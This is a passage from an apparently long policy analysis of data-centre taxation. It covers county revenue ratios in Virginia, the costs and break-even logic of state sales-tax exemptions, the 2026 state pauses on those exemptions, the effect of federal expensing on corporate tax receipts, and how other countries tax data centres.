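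NVTC's 2022 edition explains how it calculated an earlier ratio of 13.2 for Loudoun. It multiplied the number of data-centre employees in 2020 by the county's average number of pupils and residents per job, then multiplied the results by what the county spent on each pupil and resident. This gave a cost of $37 million, against tax revenue of about $488 million.

This method may overstate some costs, because it charges the county for the children of workers who live elsewhere. It also leaves out costs that depend little on how many people work at a data centre, such as the planning staff, noise enforcement, road repairs and specialised fire equipment it can require. The most important omission is the $73 million loss of school aid, which NVTC measured in the same report. If that counts as a cost, Loudoun's ratio for 2020 falls from 13.2 to 4.4, and Prince William's from 13.5 to about 3. The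 comparison with factories does not hold for these lower ratios, because a factory also reduces school aid by adding to the tax base.

It is also unclear how the ratio rose from 13 to 26. Even the $875 million that Loudoun collected in 2024 would give a ratio of only 24 if the cost had stayed at $37 million, so NVTC must have lowered its estimate of the cost or counted more revenue. The ratio is very sensitive to these choices because the cost is so small. If the true cost of services were $20 million higher, the 2020 ratio would fall from 13.2 to 8.6, though Loudoun would still collect far more than the services cost.

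The surplus in dollars is a more useful measure. After subtracting the cost of services and the lost school aid, Loudoun gained about $378 million from data centres in 2020, and Prince William about $45 million. Staff in the five Virginia counties with the most data centres also told JLARC that the industry places few direct demands on local services. So the basic claim is right. But the $26 is an average under Loudoun's tax rates, and it does not mean that another dollar spent on services would attract another $26. A county that charged a tenth of Loudoun's rates would have a ratio of 2.6 for the same buildings.

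### How far other places can repeat it

Besides its tax law, Loudoun has an existing cluster of data centres, which allows it to charge $4.15 where others charge $1.25 or less. JLARC found that among five Virginia counties with established data centres, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to 31%. It also found that remote, poorer counties cannot compete for data centres that must be close to their users. These counties may attract sites for training AI models if they have large, flat properties near high-voltage lines. But such a county would probably depend on one or two owners, and would have little to offset the lost revenue if they paused their purchases.

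Two examples suggest that smaller hosts than Loudoun County can also benefit. NVTC estimates that Culpeper County would need a real property tax rate 34% higher without its data centres, and Mecklenburg County, in rural southern Virginia, told JLARC that the revenue had helped it build schools. These examples do not show what usually happens, because NVTC's estimate assumes unchanged spending and neither example includes what the county gave up to get the project.

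To find out, researchers would need the actual tax bills of many hosts, including those with one data centre and a large abatement. The records would have to cover at least six years to capture the decline in server values and one round of replacement. They would also have to include lost state aid, the cost of services and any money the state took. The most useful cases are currently the hardest to study. JLARC withheld the revenue of counties with few data centres because publishing it would have revealed what individual companies pay. A county could solve this for its own project by granting an abatement only if the company agrees to let the county publish its yearly tax payments.

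## What state tax exemptions cost and whether they attract building

A county can tax a data centre's building and servers every year even if the state exempts their purchase from sales tax. Thirty-eight states offer such an exemption, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. In Virginia, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, its cost has reached roughly 8 to 16 times what officials once forecast. How much of that money the states wasted depends on how many data centres would have come without the exemption.

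### Forecasts and losses

In 2024 Ohio officials forecast from past use that the state's data-centre tax exemption would cost it $136 million in fiscal 2025. *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state lost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks* (Schiller, 2026) puts the loss at $2 billion with local sales taxes included. Schiller's organisation, Policy Matters Ohio, opposes the exemption.

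In February 2023, the Texas comptroller forecast that the state's data-centre tax exemption would cost $130 million in fiscal 2025. Twenty-three months later, it raised that forecast to $1 billion, LeRoy and Tarczynska report. Georgia raised its forecast for fiscal 2026 from $327 million to $2.5 billion within eight months, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

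| State | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase | What the later figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | 16 times | Reported loss |
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 | 12 times | Reported loss |
| Texas | $130 million for fiscal 2025 | $1.0 billion for fiscal 2025 | 8 times | Revised forecast |
| Georgia | $327 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026 | 8 times | Revised forecast |
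| Illinois | $10 million lost in 2020 | $370 million lost in 2023 | 37 times | Loss reported by companies |

The Illinois row shows growth, not a forecasting error. The Virginia comparison, from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*, uses fairly recent projections. Virginia first forecast a cost of only $2.1 million a year, and when legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026).

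Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expected the Texas exemption to become the country's most expensive. On current projections, Georgia's two programmes will cost more, at $2.5 billion, partly because they also waive local sales tax. Georgia's local governments will lose $1.1 billion of that total, according to a Good Jobs First release in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*, although it was the state that decided to waive the local tax.

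A second figure for Virginia in fiscal 2025, $1.9 billion, comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which adds up the savings reported by 56 companies. That total includes tax that would have gone to local governments, and no state agency checked the companies' numbers. The $1.6 billion figure appears to cover only the state's share. Boondoggle's *The Cult of Data Centers* reports that it was 118% higher than the year before, which implies about $734 million for 2024, almost exactly the state-only loss that LeRoy and Tarczynska found in Virginia's audited accounts.

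The companies' reports show a rise of only 50%, probably because the accounts recorded some of 2024's exemptions a year late. The two-year totals are close. In fiscal 2023 the state bore 74% of the total cost. If it bore the same share in 2024 and 2025, the companies' reports imply a state loss of $2.38 billion over the two years, compared with $2.33 billion in the accounts. The cost therefore probably grew fast but did not double.

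### Why the forecasts failed

No state caps how much tax one company can avoid, or how much the whole programme can cost in a year. Once officials approve a company, the cost depends on how much it buys. Legislators also set the entry requirements when data centres were much smaller. Ohio requires $100 million of investment over three years and a yearly payroll of $1.5 million, while a 1 GW site costs $38 billion in Epoch AI's model. Ohio's 2014 agreement with Amazon may run until 2055, and the state first estimated its cost at $77 million. Schiller told Bloomberg Government that the cost could reach 20 times that amount.

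A forecast that projects past use forward is unreliable when purchases are this large. Ohio's $136 million corresponds to about $2.4 billion of purchases at the state's 5.75% rate. The servers and networking for a single 1 GW site would cost $26 billion, and exempting them would cost Ohio $1.5 billion. In 2025 the companies with exemptions reported $27.2 billion of investment, according to Peak of Ohio's *Governor DeWine announces pause of data center tax exemption*. Sales tax on all of it would have been $1.56 billion, so nearly everything they bought seems to have been exempt.

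Virginia initially underestimated the cost of its data-centre tax exemption. It first put the cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, then raised that figure to $411 million a year later, after it had begun using detailed reports from the companies. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* puts the earlier estimates at $80 million to $100 million a year and the new ones at $412 million to $685 million.

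The next forecasts may also be too low. Virginia's finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to Virginia Business. If that figure covers the same taxes as the $1.6 billion, they expect the cost to fall while companies are still spending more.

Elsewhere the public cannot compare forecasts with results. According to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), Good Jobs First found that 14 states with data-centre tax breaks do not disclose the revenue they lose: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Good Jobs First believes most are breaking the public-accounting rule on tax abatements. Some states reply that no agency collects the figures, or that privacy law forbids publishing them when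 only a few companies benefit.

Partial figures sometimes emerge anyway. Indiana recently revealed that it had lost $655 million as of 2025, and that Amazon received more than 83% of that year's benefit. An estimate requested by a Wisconsin state senator put the cost to the state of four planned projects at $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterwards. Illinois's annual report, by contrast, stopped giving the yearly loss in fiscal 2023, according to Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*.

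### When an exemption pays for itself

A state that reports a large loss from a sales tax exemption may still come out ahead, depending on whether the company would have built there without it. If the company would have gone to another state, the exemption costs nothing, because there would have been no servers to tax, and the state gains whatever other taxes the project pays. The state loses the sales tax only if the company would have come anyway, and in that case it would have collected the other taxes without the exemption.

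Let E be the sales tax the state gives up on a project, R the other tax the project brings, and p the but-for share, the share of projects that come only because of the exemption. The average result for each project is then:

Net gain = pR − (1 − p)E

The exemption breaks even when the share of projects it attracted equals E ÷ (R + E), where E is the sales tax each project saves and R is the other tax each project pays. Suppose ten projects each save $100 million in sales tax and pay $170 million in other taxes. If the exemption attracted nine of them, the public gains $1,530 million from those nine and loses $100 million on the tenth, which would have been built anyway. If it attracted only two, the public gains $340 million and loses $800 million. The break-even share in this example is 37%.

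The formula treats the exemption as an incentive rather than as the correct tax policy for a business input. R should exclude the cost of public services and any tax that another use of the site would have brought in.

### What Virginia's $1.70 includes

The 1.7 in that example comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation, which compared two years of exemptions with the tax that the same companies' investments and jobs would bring over five years. The exemptions cost $3.23 billion, and the other taxes came to $5.35 billion. Supporters can therefore say that each dollar of exemptions returns about $1.70.

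This ratio does not exclude projects that would have come without the exemption. It counts all the tax from every participating company as a result of the exemption, including tax from jobs that already existed, on the theory that a data centre might close if it could not replace its servers cheaply. It also combines state and local budgets. Local governments collect $3.63 billion of the $5.35 billion, mostly from property tax, while the state bears most of the cost. Christopher Kimm of the data-centre company Equinix told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that exemptions in effect move the tax from the state to local governments.

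The table applies the formula to Virginia's figures, again assuming that the state bears 74% of the cost.

| But-for share | State | Local governments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Gains $1.3 billion | Gain $3.2 billion | Gain $4.5 billion |
| 50% | Loses $0.3 billion | Gain $1.4 billion | Gain $1.1 billion |
| 24% | Loses $1.4 billion | Gain $0.2 billion | Lose $1.2 billion |
| Break-even share | 58% | 19% | 38% |

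The combined break-even share is 38% rather than 37% because the department rounded its ratio up from 1.65. Local governments gain on balance even if the exemption attracts only one project in four, which helps to explain why county officials often defend it while state budget writers attack it. They would gain less than the table shows wherever they also granted abatements, which the department had no data on. But five years may be too short a period, since the buildings' owners will keep paying property tax after that.

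The department does assume a but-for share of 90% in a separate calculation, and concludes that Virginia and its localities are $1.25 billion better off with the exemption. This is far less than the $4.5 billion in the table because the department subtracts the whole $3.23 billion as a cost, including the tax on servers that it assumes would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. It lists this among the limitations of its method.

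The estimated return is much lower when only the state budget is counted. JLARC estimated that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of the exemption, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026). Without local revenue, the return is a similar 53 cents by the Department of Taxation's numbers. JLARC's staff put the return at 22 cents in November 2026.

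For each dollar of tax exempted, the state loses the whole dollar if the project would have come anyway and gains 48 cents if it would not have. Cardinal News notes that the 48 cents can be read as leaving the state 52 cents "in the hole", but that reading credits the exemption with all the revenue while also counting the full dollar as lost, and both cannot be true of the same project. At a return of 48 cents, the state breaks even if 68% of projects came only because of the exemption. At 22 cents, that share must be 82%. Both figures assume that JLARC had not already reduced the returns to allow for projects that would have come regardless. At a share of 90% the exemption pays in both cases, so the dispute in Virginia depends heavily on whether 90% is right.

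### How many projects exemptions attract

JLARC based its 2019 estimate of 90% on costs, according to Justice and Shepherd's *Tax Expenditure Evaluation Minnesota Data Center Equipment Exemption* (2025). The exemption was worth about 21% of a new data centre's operating costs over 20 years, and JLARC inferred that a saving so large must change most decisions. It did not observe what companies did, and it warned that it lacked the data to measure the effects accurately. Its later report, *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), lists the exemption as one of several causes of Northern Virginia's growth.

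Justice and Shepherd studied Minnesota's exemption using a nationwide database of data centres and a fixed-effects regression, which compares each state with itself over time so that permanent advantages, such as a cool climate, do not distort the result. They also allowed for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They estimated that the exemption accounted for half of data-centre activity in its early years but only 24% by 2024, because other states had introduced or loosened their own. Their method is better than JLARC's, but their data are imperfect because they had to estimate employment from floor area. The result also may not hold for Virginia's much larger cluster.

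Justice and Shepherd calculate that the exemption reduced Minnesota's revenue in every year from 2013, for a net loss of about $860 million between 2011 and 2024. But they make the same mistake as Virginia, counting the exemption as a cost even for projects it attracted. Correcting this with the but-for shares implied by their tables reduces the loss to about $550 million, with losses still in every year from 2014. On their 2024 figures, the state would have needed a but-for share of about 53% to break even, more than twice the share they found. They also estimate that each dollar of lost revenue added 98 cents to Minnesota's economy, compared with $1.19 if the state had collected and spent it.

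According to Bloomberg Government, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation found that ending Ohio's exemption would cut data-centre jobs and investment by roughly one-third. The foundation also says that each dollar of incentives returns $2.10 in state and local tax. At that rate, the exemption must attract 32% of the investment to break even, so it would barely pay for itself if it attracted a third. Using its own model, the foundation reaches a more optimistic estimate, that total revenue would fall by about $500 million without the exemption. It published that result before Ohio disclosed its $1.6 billion loss.

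In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a study mainly about jobs, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright find that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62% in counties with colocation centres. They conclude that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale companies build, and that subsidies may matter more to colocation landlords.

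Neither percentage is the share of investment that happened only because of the exemption. A sales tax of 6 or 7% alone could not amount to 62% of what a company invests, so that figure probably includes other incentives or compares many years of savings with the initial cost of the building. The 2% figure does not prove that an exemption has no effect. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that companies in Virginia saved about 4% of their total investment in fiscal 2025, and that repeals could raise the cost of new projects by upwards of 7%. A saving of 4% on a $38 billion site would be about $1.5 billion.

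Whether $1.5 billion changes a company's decision depends on the other sites available. Justice and Shepherd explain that companies first rule out places with a high risk of natural disasters, poor infrastructure or expensive electricity, and usually consider taxes only when they have a short list. People in the industry told the researchers that an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal". A tax break will rarely make up for a five-year wait for power, but it may decide between two sites that could both have power next year.

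Statements about individual projects are weak evidence because companies and officials have reasons to exaggerate. When Crusoe Energy Systems applied for a 50% exemption in Springfield, Ohio, a local development official asked the state board to grant it, calling it a "major factor" in choosing Ohio over Minnesota, Texas, California and Wyoming. Lydia Mihalik, Ohio's development director, had less reason to play down her state's incentive when she said, "I don't think it's as much of a deciding factor going forward."

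The 90% estimate therefore looks too high for hyperscale projects in 2026, when companies are short of sites with power. If the true share is closer to the Minnesota or Ohio estimates, a state like Virginia loses a good deal of its own revenue, and the state and its localities together roughly break even or lose money. Colocation may be different, but these evaluations don't separately estimate how much of it depends on the exemption.

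All of these estimates also assume that other states keep their exemptions. A state that taxes servers is at a disadvantage if its neighbours exempt them, but not if they all tax them. The but-for share is therefore probably much lower for the whole country than for any one state, since most of the projects that one state's exemption attracts would otherwise have gone to another state. A state that withdraws its exemption alone still risks losing those projects, but the risk falls as more states withdraw theirs.

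A state that is unsure what share of projects come because of its exemption can exempt half the tax instead of all of it. It then collects half the tax on projects the exemption attracts and loses only half as much on projects that would have come anyway. The break-even share therefore falls by half, from 37% to just under 19%. But a half exemption will attract fewer projects, so the state still has to judge whether the actual share would fall by less than half.

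### The retreat of 2026

Several states stopped granting exemptions in 2026, but few repealed their exemption laws. The table draws on *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Levy, Schiller, Justice, Shepherd and Leddy) and *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026).

| State | Change | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | No new exemption requests after the 1 June meeting of the state board that grants them | Governor's direction to the board |
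| Illinois | No new agreements for two years from 1 July | Governor's direction to stop processing them |
| Nebraska | Data centres lose access to the state's main business incentive programme | Governor's executive order |
| Massachusetts | The state will not yet accept applications for its exemption | Administrative decision |
| Arizona | Exemption frozen through 2029 | State budget |
| Minnesota | Electricity taxable since July 2025; equipment exemption continues to 2042 | Statute |
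| New York | Governor plans to repeal the exemption for large data centres | Proposal that needs legislation |

Nebraska's legislature also repealed an exemption for equipment that companies make in the state and use in data centres elsewhere. Maine passed a law that denies its business equipment tax exemption to data centres opening from August 2026. Washington State had already stopped exempting replacement servers, and Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the last exemption for new data centres. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that this change would raise more than $25 million a year, but the legislature has to approve it.

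A governor can impose a pause quickly, but the next governor can lift it just as quickly. Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end new exemptions, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the measure. He changed course in May 2026. A later bill to halve the exemption stalled. In late November the state Senate held a first hearing on another bill, which would bar new exemptions starting in October 2027. With only weeks left in the session, that bill is unlikely to pass, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

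Ohio's pause will also do little to reduce the state's losses soon because, as Schiller points out, companies can use their existing agreements even for new buildings. Amazon, Google and Meta, which do much of the building, all have such agreements.

The states that lose the most have been slower to act. Virginia kept its exemption and adopted a temporary electricity tax instead. The governor of Texas has called for repeal, and both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature had voted for repeal by July 2026, but in separate bills. Arizona's freeze applied to a much smaller exemption, which cost $19 million in 2024.

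Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, with a minimum investment of $25 million in the state's smallest counties and $450 million in its largest.

### Whether investment has moved

Ohio's Chamber of Commerce and building unions warned that DeWine's pause could send investment to other states. Dorsey Hager, who leads a council of construction unions in central Ohio, told Levy that developers still finalising plans might reconsider. Both groups made these predictions within days of the announcement, and neither named a project that had left.

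The tax attorney Mark Sommer told Leddy that "dozens" of data centres are coming to Kentucky. Other states' pauses on exemptions may not be the reason, because Kentucky adopted its own exemption well before them and Sommer also credits its power grid, highways and airports. The companies are coming even though Kentucky charges 6% sales tax on the energy they use, and up to 3% more for schools in many counties.

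It is too early to expect a visible shift in investment. The pauses are only about six months old, a data centre takes one to two years to build, and most projects now under construction qualified under the old rules. Minnesota's change is older, but it affected only electricity. New York will be a poor test because it halted construction of large data centres. New announcements in Ohio, Illinois and Arizona from companies without existing agreements would be more informative, especially compared with announcements from similar companies in neighbouring states that kept their exemptions. If announcements in the three states continue at a similar pace through 2027, the but-for share was low, and those states had been giving up revenue for projects they would have got anyway.

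## Effects on national tax revenue

If a data centre goes to Kentucky instead of Ohio, both states' budgets change but federal tax revenue stays about the same. The federal government has no property tax or general sales tax, and relies mainly on taxing profits and wages. A data centre therefore adds to federal revenue only if it raises the country's total profits and wages, for instance because the company would otherwise have built abroad.

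Part of a county's gain comes from the US Treasury, because companies deduct state and local taxes from their taxable profit. A company that pays a county $100 million in property tax can owe up to $21 million less in federal tax. Conversely, when a state exempts a company from $100 million in sales tax, the company has less to deduct and can owe up to $21 million more in federal tax.

### How expensing delays tax

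With expensing, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers deducts the whole cost at once and, at the 21% federal rate, cuts that year's tax by $21 billion. If it could deduct only 20% a year, it would save $4.2 billion, so expensing costs the Treasury $16.8 billion in the first year. The company then has nothing left to deduct on those servers, so it pays $4.2 billion more in each of the next four years than under the slower method. The Treasury gets the $16.8 billion back but has to borrow in the meantime, which at 5% interest costs about $1.9 billion, or just under 2% of the price of the servers.

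As long as companies buy more servers each year, deductions for new servers outweigh the extra tax on old ones. The table shows what happens if purchases triple, level off and then fall.

| Year | Servers bought | Deduction with expensing | Deduction at 20% a year | Effect of expensing on that year's tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion | −$16.8 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $60 billion | −$29.4 billion |
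| 3 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $120 billion | −$37.8 billion |
| 4 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $180 billion | −$25.2 billion |
| 5 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $240 billion | −$12.6 billion |
| 6 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $280 billion | −$4.2 billion |
| 7 | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | None |
| 8 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $260 billion | +$33.6 billion |

By the seventh year, companies have postponed $126 billion of tax. The total stays at that level as long as they buy $300 billion a year, so the government begins to recover the money only when they buy less.

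The 2017 tax law was phasing out the immediate deduction for equipment. Companies could deduct 40% of the cost at once in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and after that they would have had only ordinary depreciation. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. The old rules would have allowed a first-year deduction of about 36% in 2026, including ordinary depreciation, so the act reduces that year's tax on $100 billion of servers by $13.4 billion. The reduction is $16.8 billion when compared with ordinary depreciation alone. Owners must still deduct the cost of the building's shell, a small part of the investment, over 39 years.

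With expensing, the Treasury in effect pays 21% of the price of the servers and later takes 21% of what they earn. On $100 billion of servers, it pays $21 billion. If the servers earn $150 billion after running costs, it collects $31.5 billion. If they earn only $60 billion, it collects $12.6 billion and loses $8.4 billion. Slower deductions would change the timing of these sums but not the totals, so the long-run effect on revenue depends much more on whether AI is profitable than on the depreciation schedule.

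Borrowing makes the tax treatment more generous. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the code subsidises debt-financed data centres and so increases financial risk. A company that borrows $100 billion at 5% to buy servers deducts $5 billion of interest a year in addition to the cost of the servers. The interest deduction saves it $1.05 billion in tax a year. Many lenders owe tax on that interest, but pension funds generally do not. Expensing already removes the tax on an investment that only just covers its cost of capital, so deducting the interest as well subsidises such an investment.

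### What has happened to federal receipts

Corporate tax receipts have fallen sharply while profits have risen. They fell by $77 billion, or 15%, in fiscal 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates 2025 Deficit Totaled $1.8 Trillion*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, has tracked a further fall in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) put receipts for the first eight months at $210 billion, down from $298 billion a year earlier. After eleven months they were down by $96 billion, or 25%, according to Faler's *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (2026). Most of that shortfall had appeared by the end of May.

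In April the White House forecast that corporate tax receipts would fall from $452.1 billion in fiscal 2025 to $398.6 billion in 2026, then recover to $440.1 billion in 2027. If September's payments matched the previous year's, the 2026 total was closer to $356 billion. Receipts would then have to rise by almost a quarter in 2027 to meet the forecast, which seems unlikely if companies keep increasing their purchases as planned.

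CBO attributes the decline to larger deductions for investment and says that rising corporate income would otherwise have increased receipts. Data centres are only part of the explanation, because every industry can use the deductions. Faler lists other causes: many companies finished paying a one-time tax on overseas profits in 2025, the 2025 law expanded deductions for research, and the Treasury Department loosened a minimum tax on large companies, which Meta says saved it billions of dollars. Tariffs and tariff refunds also complicate the comparison.

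Goldman Sachs expects AI spending in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes on servers and networking, as in Epoch AI's cost model, deducting the full $400 billion in the first year instead of 20% of it reduces that year's tax by up to $67 billion. The actual reduction must be smaller, because some buyers have no taxable profit and others now pay more tax because they have already deducted the full cost of older servers. Still, spending on AI equipment is large enough to account for a substantial part of the decline.

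The companies' accounts are consistent with this. In July 2026, Microsoft reported a current tax bill of $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion a year earlier, even though its income had risen sharply. Current tax is what a company estimates it owes for the year, which can differ from the cash it pays that year. Meta's federal tax came to 3.5% of its 2025 profits, according to *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, from the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. Expensing is only part of the reason, because Meta also claims a research tax credit for data-centre equipment, which reduces its tax permanently.

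ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* finds that 706 profitable companies paid an average federal tax rate of 10.4% on $1.88 trillion of US profits in 2025. At the full 21% rate, they would have paid about $199 billion more. According to ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks*, 42% of that amount, or about $84 billion, went to Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Groz (2026), in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, gives a similar sum for companies tied to data-centre construction.

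These totals are a fair measure of how little tax the companies owe now, but they overstate the Treasury's permanent loss because they include tax that the companies will pay later, for example in 2028, as well as tax they will never pay. An analyst would have to divide each company's savings into deferrals, credits and lower rates to separate the two.

The 2025 law's supporters point to other taxes. The House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) says that CBO raised its estimate of non-tariff revenue by $50 billion, and credits the law's "pro-growth" policies. Total receipts rose by $169 billion in fiscal 2026, to $5.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). But they fell by half a percentage point as a share of GDP, and revenue that beats a forecast does not prove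 that a tax cut caused it. The committee is right to look beyond corporate tax, because when AI companies' shares rise, employees owe income tax on stock awards and investors owe it on the gains they realise. The boom may therefore raise personal tax revenue while lowering corporate tax revenue.

The corporate shortfall equals about 5% of the $1.99 trillion deficit. CBO estimates that the 2025 law as a whole adds $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2035. When the law passed, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that expensing would account for a small part of that, about $363 billion over ten years. That estimate is probably too low now, because companies have invested more than CBO expected.

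Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to reduce the tax breaks for investment in data centres. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that Congress can pass tax changes through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A cut to these breaks would therefore be easier to pass than most AI regulation, though the president could still veto it.

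### How much construction adds to GDP

Higher GDP usually brings in more tax, so supporters of data centres often cite the industry's contribution to economic growth. Estimates of the industry's share of that growth range from almost none to nearly all, mainly because economists disagree on how to treat imports.

GDP measures what a country produces. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that pays for imported parts, statisticians record $100 of investment and subtract $70 of imports, which leaves $30 of domestic production. American data centres import most of their chips and many finished servers, mainly from Asia.

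| Estimate | Period | Treatment of imports | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard economist | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | 92% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | First three quarters of 2025 | Not subtracted | 39%, or about 1 percentage point |
| MRB Partners, investment research firm | First three quarters of 2025 | Subtracted | 20–25%, or 0.4–0.5 points |
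| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |

Furman's figure covers all information-processing equipment and software, including purchases unrelated to AI. It also comes from a half-year when the rest of the economy barely grew, so almost any growing industry would have accounted for a large share of growth. The estimates that subtract imports are better measures of what construction added to American production. They may be somewhat too low, because American companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make, and trade statistics do not capture all of that design work.

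None of the four figures shows how much smaller the economy would have been without data centres. The electricians who wire them would mostly have worked on other projects, and the money would have financed other investment or gone back to shareholders. Furman suggested that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of the lost growth. That was a rough guess, but it shows how far the net effect could be below even a correct accounting figure.

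After construction, a data centre adds to GDP every year through the computing it sells, and adds more if its customers become more productive. Federal revenue was 16.7% of GDP in fiscal 2026, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). At that average, a 0.5% rise in GDP, the larger of the two gains from AI that Muller considered, would bring in about $27 billion a year, and a 0.1% rise about $5 billion. The extra revenue would be lower at first because companies would still be deducting the cost of new servers from the extra profits.

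Much of that gain might have come without expensing. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler the idea that companies are building because of the tax laws "doesn't pass the laugh test". At 5% interest, expensing $400 billion of servers costs the Treasury about $7.6 billion by delaying tax. Taxes on about $46 billion of extra output would cover that at the average rate, but only output that expensing caused should count.

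Earlier evidence gives more reason to think that accelerated deductions increase investment. The economists Eric Zwick and James Mahon found in 2017 that previous rounds raised eligible investment by about 10% in 2001–04 and 17% in 2008–10. But small companies responded much more strongly than large ones, and the largest cloud companies now have more trouble finding electricity than money, so probably only a small share of their investment depends on the deductions.

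### Which country taxes the profit

A country usually taxes only part of the profit that foreign-owned servers on its territory help to earn. Under most tax treaties, it can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business. A server that the company owns and operates can qualify, but rented space on another company's server usually does not.

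Large cloud companies commonly avoid this question by having a local subsidiary run the data centre. The parent pays the subsidiary for its services, and tax rules require the price to be one that unrelated companies would have agreed. That price is usually the subsidiary's costs plus a modest margin.

Suppose a company sells $2 billion of computing a year with the help of a data centre that its subsidiary runs in another country. The subsidiary's power, staff and depreciation cost $1 billion, and the parent pays it $1.15 billion. The parent spends another $350 million on software and sales. The host country can then tax a profit of $150 million, and the parent's country a profit of $500 million. At rates of 25% and 21%, the host collects $37.5 million and the parent's country $105 million. Most of the profit is taxed where the company holds its software, brand and customer contracts, which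 can be a country with few of its servers.

An international agreement on a 15% minimum tax limits how much companies can gain from this. A host country can top up its own tax on large multinationals to 15%. In January 2026, however, governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let one country tax profits earned in another.

Full expensing does not apply to servers that a company uses mainly abroad, so the US Treasury may collect more tax in the year of purchase if an American company builds in another country than if it builds at home. Over the life of the servers, the Treasury would probably collect less, because it generally taxes foreign subsidiaries' profits at a lower rate, gives credit for most of the foreign tax they pay, and loses the tax on wages and local business that the site would have supported.

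### Tax policy in other countries

Ireland collects a lot of corporate tax and devotes an unusually large share of its electricity to data centres, but the two are only loosely connected. Corporation tax raised about €28 billion in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, and receipts rose again in 2025. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, estimates that three companies pay nearly half of the tax. Multinationals book large profits in Ireland because they hold intellectual property and run international sales there. Those profits are taxed at 12.5%, or 15% for the largest groups since 2024. The companies could keep much of that business in Ireland while placing new servers elsewhere. Data centres may help to keep them in the country, but Ireland's total receipts do not show how much tax another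 data centre would add.

India has chosen to give up tax on the owner's profit and tax the local operation instead. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers outside India from Indian data centres. The companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit remains taxable. If a related company runs the data centre, India will accept a profit margin of 15% on that company's costs, the same margin as in the example above.

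The tax holiday may cost India little revenue, because without it many foreign companies would avoid creating a permanent establishment there. Its main value to them is the certainty that India will not later tax a share of their worldwide profits. For American companies, part of the benefit could go to the US Treasury, because a company that pays no Indian tax during the holiday has none to subtract from its US tax bill.

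Nordic countries used cheap electricity and low electricity taxes to attract data centres, but two have since moved to end the tax discount. Sweden cut the tax for data centres by more than 95% in 2017 and abolished the discount in July 2023. Finland's government announced in 2025 that data centres would lose their reduced rate from July 2026. The change raises the tax from 0.05 cents to about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds roughly €19 million a year for a data centre with a constant load of 100 MW. That increase is about twice Virginia's new electricity tax.

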